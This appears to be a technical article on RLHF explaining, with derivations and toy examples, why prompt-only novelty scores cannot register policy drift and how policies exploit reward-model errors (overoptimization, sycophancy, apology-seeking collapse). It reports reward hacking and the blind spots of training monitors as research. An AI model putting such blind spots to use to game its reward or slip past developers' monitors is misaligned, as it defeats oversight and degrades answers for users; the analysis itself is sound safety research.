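# Why prompt-only novelty scores miss policy drift during RLHF

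## RLHF, reward models and novelty scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method's role as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. By 2026 it is one of several stages in training a commercial model.

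Suppose someone asks a model, "What is the capital of Peru?" Before RLHF, the model answers in one line, naming Lima. After RLHF, it answers in five bulleted lines: a cheerful remark about the question, Lima in bold, a fact about the city's history, another about its food, and an offer to explain more. A monitor that looks only for unusual questions can't detect this change in behavior, because the question is the same both times.

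The Peru answers are invented, but real ones look much the same. Lambert gives the prompt "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" to two versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The version from before preference training writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The later version writes a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert judges that the two contain similar information. The training was direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of RLHF that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Length in particular tends to increase, because the average rater likes longer and fuller answers.

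### The training loop

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, on hired labelers' example answers to about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning produces a model that answers in roughly the right form. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy of it usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

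OpenAI's labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields a set of pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from supervised models.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of such a pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Asked who the South African president is, one model replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replies that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer, which has the right name but is also longer and more hedged. The label does not record which of these differences decided the preference, so a reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to reward correct names, hedging or length.

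The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To train it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

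With rewards of 3 and 1 the gap is 2, and the predicted chance is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. As Liu and colleagues point out, the comparisons only identify differences in reward: add ten points to every score and the loss stays exactly where it was. So a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. It certainly does not indicate whether the reward model has ever met a response like the one it is scoring.

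In the last step OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The full objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

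The first part is the average reward over prompts from the set $D$ and the policy's own responses to them. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers often estimate it token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), as a difference of log-probabilities.

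In a toy version of the Peru case, only two answers exist, the short one and the bulleted one. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training swaps the two numbers. The KL divergence is then 1.76. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.18, so the swap improves the training objective whenever it raises the average reward by more than that. The penalty reflects the change in answers because it compares response probabilities for each prompt. But it is the same size whether the change helps the reader or only raises the reward model's score.

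*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of RLHF to text. One reason the researchers gave for the penalty was that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. They assumed that such a range exists and that a policy tends to leave it during training.

### What moves during training and what stays put

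Each update changes the policy, and with it the distribution of responses. The reference policy stays frozen, and so does the reward model unless the developers stop to collect new comparisons. The prompts don't change either. Lambert notes that in the standard setup they come from a fixed dataset, and the model's answer to one prompt does not determine the next.

RLHF on a fixed prompt set changes the responses a reward model sees, by design, but not the prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *response shift*, in which the prompts are the same kind as in training but the responses come from a different source, such as a policy that has since had more training. In a *prompt shift*, the prompts come from a different distribution than in training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected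 Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the reward model's growing inaccuracy to responses that no longer resemble the ones it trained on. They correct for this by weighting the old comparisons according to how much likelier the current policy is than the supervised model to write the responses in them. The probability of the prompt cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that weight.

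Sometimes the prompts change too. Developers can draw the prompts for the reinforcement learning step from a new domain. In a conversation of several turns, the policy's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, so changes in its responses also change the prompts. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons, which moves the reward model's training data toward what the policy now writes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy with the refreshed reward model 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, refreshing made little difference.

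### Novelty scores

A reward model returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the reward model may have to extrapolate if the policy finds styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the preference data. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary reward models provide no principled measure of how far to trust their scores.

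One workaround is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. This works to a degree, but every model has to be held in memory and run on each response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) set out to avoid this in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. A *novelty score* takes less memory and computation, because it needs only the text and a record of familiar text. A neural network, often the reward model itself, turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The developer does the same for a reference set, such as the reward model's training data or the supervised model's responses, and measures how far the new embedding lies from the reference ones. A large distance is a warning that the text is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, and that the reward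 may be unreliable.

The usual yardstick is the Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding $e$ and a reference set with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D_M(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If reference answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, an answer of 160 words lies at distance 3. If the standard deviation were 60, the same answer would lie at distance 1, which is unremarkable. In many dimensions, the covariance matrix accounts for how much the reference set varies in every direction, so a small step in a direction where the set hardly varies can add more distance than a large step where it varies a lot.

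The developer can then subtract the distance from the reward, which steers the policy away from unfamiliar text, or flag the response for a person to review. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) do versions of both. They subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance during training, and they track the share of responses at distances that fewer than 1% of reference responses should reach. They treat a rise in that share as a signal to stop training.

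Researchers usually evaluate a novelty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen shifted case above a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a model that was trained to summarize BBC articles and then given articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Although the input itself had changed, the Mahalanobis distance of the article detected the shift less well (AUROC 0.651) than that of the model's summary (0.944).

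However, an AUROC is only as informative as its definition of a "shifted case". Ren and colleagues tested whether their scores could distinguish articles from different sources. Distinguishing badly rewarded responses from well rewarded ones is a different task, and a score that does well on the first can do poorly on the second.

### Three ways to score the Peru answer

A *prompt-only score* compares a prompt's embedding with those of other prompts. "What is the capital of Peru?" is an ordinary geography question, so its score is low. The score is the same before and after training because the input to the calculation doesn't change.

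A *pooled response score* compares the five bulleted lines with reference responses to all prompts together, so the result depends on what the reference set contains. The bullets stand out if the set is mostly plain prose. But if it holds thousands of bulleted answers to requests for packing lists and birthday ideas, five cheerful bullets look normal, and the score doesn't detect what is odd about them.

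They are odd because they answer a question with a one-word answer. A *prompt-conditional score* measures how unusual a response is for its particular prompt, so it should be high here. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) defines an out-of-distribution sample in a similar way, as a response with a low probability given its prompt under the reward model's training data. This probability is hard to compute because most datasets contain only a few responses to each prompt. Embedding the prompt and response together is not enough to make a score prompt-conditional. Zhang and colleagues embed them together but compare the result with all the training pairs at once, so their score is pooled in the sense used here.

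### Drift and exploitation

If a score does pick out the bulleted answer, it has detected only *policy drift*, meaning that the model now responds differently to the same prompts. Training is meant to produce such changes. If people asking about Peru like the extra facts, the change is an improvement, and a penalty on novelty would discourage it.

*Exploitation* is narrower and means that the policy gains reward from the reward model's errors rather than from better responses. The usual symptom is *overoptimization*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such responses, and the training run collapsed. That case is clearly exploitation, but the bulleted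 answer about Lima is harder to classify. Inspecting its embedding can't settle the question, because the classification depends on whether the response is actually better.

A policy can also exploit a reward model with responses that don't look novel. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can win them better ratings. If raters favored confident wrong answers throughout the comparison data, a reward model trained on it will favor them too, even in text that looks familiar. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares policies trained with increasingly strong penalties for leaving the reference policy. As the penalty increased, responses moved steadily closer to the center of the reward model's training data, while disagreement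 among an ensemble of reward models steadily rose. The rank correlations were perfect, one negative and one positive, which establishes the order of the policies but not the size of the effect. Disagreement is only a proxy for error, but a distance score would have rated the policies whose responses produced the most disagreement as the safest.

Miao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward model lay far from the supervised model's responses. They report that this separation appeared only inside a reward model they had designed to discard irrelevant features, not inside a standard one.

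Any novelty score needs two checks. The first is whether the score changes when the policy's responses change and the prompts do not. If it does, the second is whether the responses it flags are the ones the reward model scores incorrectly. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other.

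## Theory: why a prompt-only score cannot register a change in the policy

A prompt-only score gives the Peru question the same value before and after RLHF. The same is true of whole prompt sets under two assumptions. The first is that prompts come from a fixed distribution $P(x)$. The second is that the score $s(x)$ is frozen, meaning that its formula, reference set and embedding network do not change during training. Standard RLHF usually meets the first assumption. Liu and colleagues describe it as often being a *contextual bandit* problem, with prompts drawn independently from one distribution.

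### Telling one checkpoint from another

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at some point in training. Running it on the prompts produces pairs $(x,y)$ with probability $P(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, while the reference policy produces them with probability $P(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The KL divergence between these two joint distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\pi \,\|\, P\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

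The factor $P(x)$ cancels, leaving the average, over prompts, of how far the policy has moved on each one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) defines the policy's divergence from its starting point in the same way, and the RLHF objective already penalizes this quantity.

If the prompts had also changed, from $P$ to some other distribution $Q$, the sum would have a second term, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$. A prompt-only score can detect only this term, which is zero when the prompts are fixed. Suppose half the prompts in a set are the Peru question, where swapping the answers gave a divergence of 1.76, and the other half are a question whose answers did not change. The divergence between the joint distributions is then 0.88, even though the divergence between the prompt distributions is 0.

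By symmetry, the AUROC is 0.5 when ties count as half. If we draw one prompt from the stream that the early checkpoint answers and one from the stream that the late checkpoint answers, both come from $P$. Their scores therefore have the same distribution, and the late prompt is as likely to score higher as lower. This holds however good the embedding is and however far the policy has moved, so even a perfect detector of unusual prompts would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this task.

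If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the measured AUROC is exactly 0.5. If each answers a separate random batch of 1,000 prompts, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.013, so a reading of 0.51 is within sampling noise.

### Subtracting a penalty that depends only on the prompt

If a developer uses the score during training to subtract a penalty $c(x)$ that is large for unusual prompts, the best policy stays the same. The new reward is $r(x,y) - c(x)$, and its average is lower than the old one by $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[c(x)]$. This amount doesn't depend on the responses, so every policy loses the same amount. The argument also covers real neural networks, which cannot set their response probabilities for each prompt independently.

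For an idealized policy that can, there is an explicit formula for the optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Subtracting $c(x)$ from the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(-c(x)/\beta)$, so the factor cancels.

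Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy and, under the Bradley-Terry model, predict the same human preferences. So the predicted preferences stay the same even if the reward shifts by a different amount for each prompt, for example ten points up for every answer about Peru and three down for every answer about cooking. DPO relies on this to avoid computing $Z(x)$, which is very hard to compute. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

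A prompt-only score also makes no difference in other uses of a reward, such as *best-of-n* selection, where the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A penalty based on the score lowers all $n$ rewards by the same amount, so the system still returns the same response.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, also samples a group of responses to each prompt. It turns their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into *advantages*, which determine how strongly to reinforce each response:

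$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

In GRPO, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 give advantages of about −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Subtracting a penalty of 5 from each reward changes them to −5, −4 and −2 but leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO can also cancel a multiplier. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which aims to adjust the training pressure for each prompt, shows that scaling right-or-wrong rewards by a prompt-dependent factor has no effect if GRPO standardizes them afterwards. The paper therefore applies the factor after standardization.

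*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that an added reward contributes nothing to the advantages in GRPO once it stops varying within the group. A prompt penalty never varies within the group, because every response in the group answers the same prompt. Responses to one prompt do differ in length, so a length penalty can affect the advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) finds that an additive length term passes into the advantage and can steer the policy even on prompts where the task reward hardly differs between responses.

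Finally, there are policy-gradient methods that use the raw reward. They multiply the reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability, so the penalty's expected contribution for a prompt is

$$-\,c(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\,c(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\,c(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

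A prompt-only term adds zero to the gradient on average, but it can still change individual updates. A single sampled response gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a prompt-only term can make the noise smaller or larger. Reinforcement learning uses such terms, called baselines, to make it smaller. Rafailov and colleagues note that their own prompt-only term has no effect on the optimum, but that leaving it out could make learning unstable. A novelty penalty that wasn't designed as a baseline may well increase the noise.

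### Where the gap between proxy and gold opens

The penalty fails because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The reward model's harmful errors are the ones that differ between responses to the same prompt, and a third derivation shows this. Write $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the optimization pressure, $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $g$ for the gold reward. The optimal policy at pressure $\eta$ is

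$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\hat r(x,y)\big)$$

Differentiating its logarithm shows how each response's probability changes as the pressure rises:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log \pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \hat r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\eta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y')\big]$$

A response gains probability if its proxy reward is above the current average for that prompt, and loses it otherwise. For any property $f(x,y)$ of the responses, such as length or quality, the average then changes at the rate

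$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta(\cdot \mid x)}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(f,\hat r\big)$$

This says that optimization increases whatever goes along with a high proxy reward among the policy's current responses to the prompt. Now let $f$ be the reward model's error, $\hat r - g$, and average over prompts:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r - g\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(\hat r - g,\;\hat r\big)\Big]$$

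The gap between proxy and gold grows at a rate equal to the average within-prompt covariance between the proxy and its error. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same covariance identity, for a tilted distribution of inputs, to state when a proxy rises while the true value stalls or falls. This happens when the proxy is not constant and its covariance with the true value is zero or negative.

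Suppose the Peru question has three possible answers. A is "I don't know", B is "Lima", and C is the five bulleted lines. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the reward model badly overrates the bullets.

| Pressure $\eta$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL from reference |
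|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.83 | 0.53 | 1.88 |

For $\eta = 1$, multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^3$ gives 0.5, 1.09 and 2.01. These sum to 3.60, and dividing by the sum gives the second row. At first both rewards rise, because the policy moves probability from "I don't know" to answers that score higher on both. The covariance of gold with proxy is 0.235 at $\eta = 0$ and reaches zero near $\eta = 0.96$, where mean gold peaks at 0.58. Beyond that point the policy mainly moves probability from "Lima" to the bullets, so gold falls while the proxy keeps rising. As $\eta$ grows without limit, mean gold falls to 0.5, which is still slightly above its starting value, so overoptimization here undoes only part of the improvement.

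Subtracting a prompt penalty of 5 changes the proxy rewards to −5, −4 and −2 but leaves every probability in the table the same. At $\eta = 1$, the mean reward on the developer's chart drops from 1.98 to −3.02, and the policy still writes the bullets 56% of the time. The penalty does make the gradient noisier. With one adjustable number per answer and one sampled answer per update, the gradient's total variance at the reference policy rises from about 1.2 to 9.5. By contrast, a penalty of 2.5 on answer C alone would raise mean gold at $\eta = 2$ from 0.53 to 0.83, but the developer would have to know to penalize C.

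The covariance formula also shows which reward errors are harmful. If a reward model overrates every answer about medicine by four points, it will do badly on a test that pools all topics, but the error will not change the policy's behavior, because a constant has no covariance with anything. If the model is right on average for each prompt but overrates bulleted answers by one point, the policy will learn to write bullets. Gans reaches a similar result by splitting the reward into true quality and a spurious feature. The distortion depends on how the spurious feature varies with quality among the responses to one prompt, and its effect grows with optimization pressure.

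Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this analysis to agreement with a false belief the user has expressed. Under weak optimization pressure, agreement increases if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger pressure can reverse this effect, because rare responses with extremely high rewards begin to dominate. They prove a corresponding result for best-of-n, where agreement increases if it is positively correlated with a power of the response's reward rank.

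A prompt score can still be useful because the within-prompt covariance differs from prompt to prompt. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the change also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the starting model agrees with the user, so it nearly vanishes on questions where the model almost always corrects the user. A prompt score that detects false beliefs could therefore mark the conversations where sycophancy is likely to grow, and within a single checkpoint it might separate good responses from bad ones with an AUROC well above 0.5. But it would mark the same conversations before training began, so someone still has to check the responses to see whether sycophancy has grown.

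Real policies only approximate the exponential formula, but researchers can construct the idealized policy directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does so by sampling 8,192 reference responses to each test prompt, reweighting them by the exponential of the proxy reward, and computing the average gold reward. It uses the same prompts at every level of optimization pressure.

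### Familiar states, unfamiliar actions

The same problem arose in offline reinforcement learning before RLHF became common. There, an algorithm learns from a fixed log of past decisions, such as a hospital's records of patients' conditions and treatments, and cannot try new actions. It fits a value function that estimates how good each action would be in each state, then looks for a policy that picks high-valued actions. As Sergey Levine and colleagues explained in a 2020 tutorial, the algorithm uses the value function during training only in states from the log, but the actions come from the new policy, and the log may contain nothing like them. If the estimate for an unfamiliar action happens to be too high, the policy selects that action.

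This also describes a policy exploiting a reward model, if "state" is read as "prompt" and "action" as "response". *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point for RLHF, that the proxy reward agrees with the gold reward only while the responses resemble the starting policy's. A penalty on unfamiliar patients would not help the hospital choose a treatment, because it lowers the value of every treatment for a given patient equally.

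*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the connection. It considers a developer who buys a limited number of expert labels to correct an automated judge before optimizing against it. The paper bounds the resulting loss by the judge's remaining error multiplied by a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio between how likely an optimized policy is to write an output and how likely the labeling sample was to include it. A judge that is accurate on the labeled sample can therefore still lead to a large loss if the optimized policy writes outputs that the sample was unlikely to include. Offline reinforcement learning uses similar ratios.

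Their simplest model has no prompts in it at all. The base model writes a bad output with probability $\epsilon$, and the judge overrates bad outputs, giving them $\gamma$ where the true reward is −1. Good outputs get 0 from both. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, the judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is only 0.04. Optimization at pressure $\eta$ raises the share of bad outputs to

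$$\frac{\epsilon\, e^{\eta\gamma}}{1 - \epsilon + \epsilon\, e^{\eta\gamma}}$$

which is 50% at $\eta = 4.6$ and 99.6% at $\eta = 10$. Labeling the base model's typical outputs is a slow way to find the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct bad outputs and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Then their theorem implies that even 186,000 labels would, with 95% probability, leave at least 73% of the outputs bad at $\eta = 10$. Sampling from a distribution designed to cover where optimization might lead needs about 20,000 labels to correct them all with the same probability. The labels have to follow the responses.

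The analogy is limited because actions in most offline problems affect later states. A penalty on unfamiliar states therefore influences the policy, which can avoid the actions that lead to them. In single-turn RLHF, a response doesn't affect which prompts come later, so the policy can't avoid a penalty on unfamiliar prompts by changing its responses.

### When a prompt score does respond

All of this depends on the two assumptions and on the developer subtracting the score from the reward. Several ordinary practices violate one of these conditions.

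A developer can use the score to filter or weight training prompts. This protects against a reward model that is unreliable on unfamiliar prompts, which is a separate problem from policy drift. Later experiments measure how much damage such prompts do. If the policy could treat each prompt separately, giving a prompt more weight would not change the best response to it. But a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so emphasizing one prompt affects its behavior on others.

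Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. They trained it with GRPO on about 8,500 competition problems, using an automatic check of the answers as the reward. One version gave more weight to problems that the frozen starting model found more probable as text, which amounts to a frozen prompt-only novelty score. The weighting alone reduced the policy's KL divergence from the reference from 0.060 to 0.011. Average accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 68.8% to 76.1% across sampling temperatures (which control how random the model's word choices are) up to 1.0. So a frozen prompt score can change how the policy develops, even though the distribution of scores over the training set stays the same.

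Multiplying the reward $r(x,y)$ by a prompt-only factor $a(x)$ also works in some setups. The KL-regularized optimum then becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(a(x)\,r(x,y)/\beta)$. A small $a(x)$ on unusual prompts keeps the policy closer to the reference there, as a larger $\beta$ would. The developer sets $a(x)$ in advance as a precaution, and it does not change with the policy's behavior.

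Choosing the best 30% of a large mixed dataset requires comparing rewards between questions, unlike choosing the best of several answers to one question. A reward shift that depends only on the prompt can therefore move all the answers to a question above or below the cutoff.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each scored all 1,512 responses. The 454 responses that each model scored highest had a mean human rating between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and selection by human rating would give 3.73.

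They then had two small models write twelve other responses to each prompt, and subtracted the mean reward of those responses from each score. This leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and lowered the mean rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. This happened because some prompts in HelpSteer have better answers than others. The raw scores partly reflected those differences, and the subtraction removed that information.

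In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. One version learned the correct average rating of each prompt's responses, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third learned only the differences within each prompt. The third version ranked responses to the same prompt best, getting 76.1% of pairs right at the larger size, compared with 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But the version with correct averages selected better data, beating the third by 0.12 points and the shuffled version by 0.11.

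The experiments show that a prompt term can change data selection, but none of these prompt offsets was a novelty score, so it remains unknown whether a novelty term would improve selection. It is also unclear how much a policy gains from better selection. Two AI judges found no difference between policies trained on data selected with the subtraction and those trained on data selected without it.

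In a chat with several turns, the policy's earlier answers are part of the next prompt. If the policy has started using bullets in those answers, a score of the whole context can reflect them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the policy's KL divergence as an average over the states the policy reaches, so it depends on the policy's earlier words as well as its next ones.

Penalties also behave differently here. *SocialRL* (2026) describes a form of GRPO that samples several conversations from one starting prompt and normalizes the rewards of all their turns together. A penalty on the context would not cancel, because it would differ between turns and between conversations. It would in effect be a delayed response score that detects the bullets one turn late and misses the last answer. If the developers instead take conversation histories from old logs and train only the final reply,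 the contexts stay fixed and the original result holds.

Some training systems sample prompts adaptively, for example by dropping questions that the policy already answers correctly every time. The prompt distribution then depends on the policy, so the average prompt score can drift during training. GRPO has a mild form of this effect built in. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal to that update. As the policy improves, different prompts drop out. A prompt score computed only on the remaining prompts may change, but it reflects only which questions are still hard. If the policy changed its style but kept the same success rate on every question, the score would stay the same.

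The proof assumes a frozen score. A score that uses the changing policy's own weights can change even when the prompts stay the same, because a language model also assigns a probability to the prompt's text, and this probability changes with the weights. Zhou and colleagues measure this drift with *query-level KL*, a divergence between the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to the training questions. Under ordinary GRPO, the query-level KL reached 0.97 even though the questions never changed, while the KL divergence of the responses was 0.06.

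The paper treats this drift as a cause of instability, and penalizing it in place of the usual response divergence raised accuracy on MATH500 from 68.8% to 80.9% over the same range of temperatures. But query-level KL is a poor monitor of the responses in the paper's own results. In the run with that penalty, it was 0.004, less than a hundredth of its value under ordinary GRPO, even though the responses had moved further from the reference, with a divergence of 0.10 compared with 0.06. A developer watching only the prompt side would have wrongly concluded that the responses had drifted more under ordinary GRPO.

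## Theory: scores that read the response, pooled or conditional on the prompt

When a novelty score uses the response, the choice of what to compare it with often matters more than the distance formula. A pooled score, which compares the response with responses to many prompts, is easy to compute, but it can rate a drifted response as less novel than the original. A prompt-conditional score avoids this error but needs more data or more computation.

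### Pooled scores

The Mahalanobis distance summarizes the reference embeddings by their mean and covariance matrix. A nearest-neighbor score keeps all of them instead, and returns the distance from a new embedding $e$ to the $k$-th closest one, $e_{(k)}$:

$$D_k(e) = \lVert e - e_{(k)} \rVert$$

It assumes nothing about the shape of the reference set, but it has to search the set for every new response. Some pooled scores embed the response alone, and others embed the prompt and response together.

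The Mahalanobis distance adds very little computation. RLHF already runs the reward model on every response, so the embedding is already available. The developer inverts the covariance matrix once, and each distance then takes on the order of $d^2$ multiplications for an embedding of $d$ numbers, as Zhang, Ton and colleagues note for their own pooled score. With $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for every token that a reward model with 8 billion parameters reads.

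The size of the reference set is a bigger problem. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are at least 4,097 reference responses. Even with more than that, the distances are biased. Suppose the embeddings have 1,000 dimensions and the reference set contains 2,000 normally distributed responses. Their squared distances average about 1,000, but those of new responses from the same distribution average about 2,000, because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the sample. A developer who sets an alarm threshold on the reference responses will get false alarms on nearly every new one. Setting the threshold on separate responses prevents this, and with 100,000 reference responses the bias shrinks to about 1%.

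Developers can also reduce the number of dimensions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes a variant that first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. If a policy drifts in one of the discarded directions, the score will miss it.

### How the prompt adds noise

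Write $u$ for the embedding of a prompt and $v$ for the embedding of a response, and suppose that the pair follows a joint Gaussian distribution. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The density of the pair is the density of the prompt times the density of the response given the prompt. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the squared distances add:

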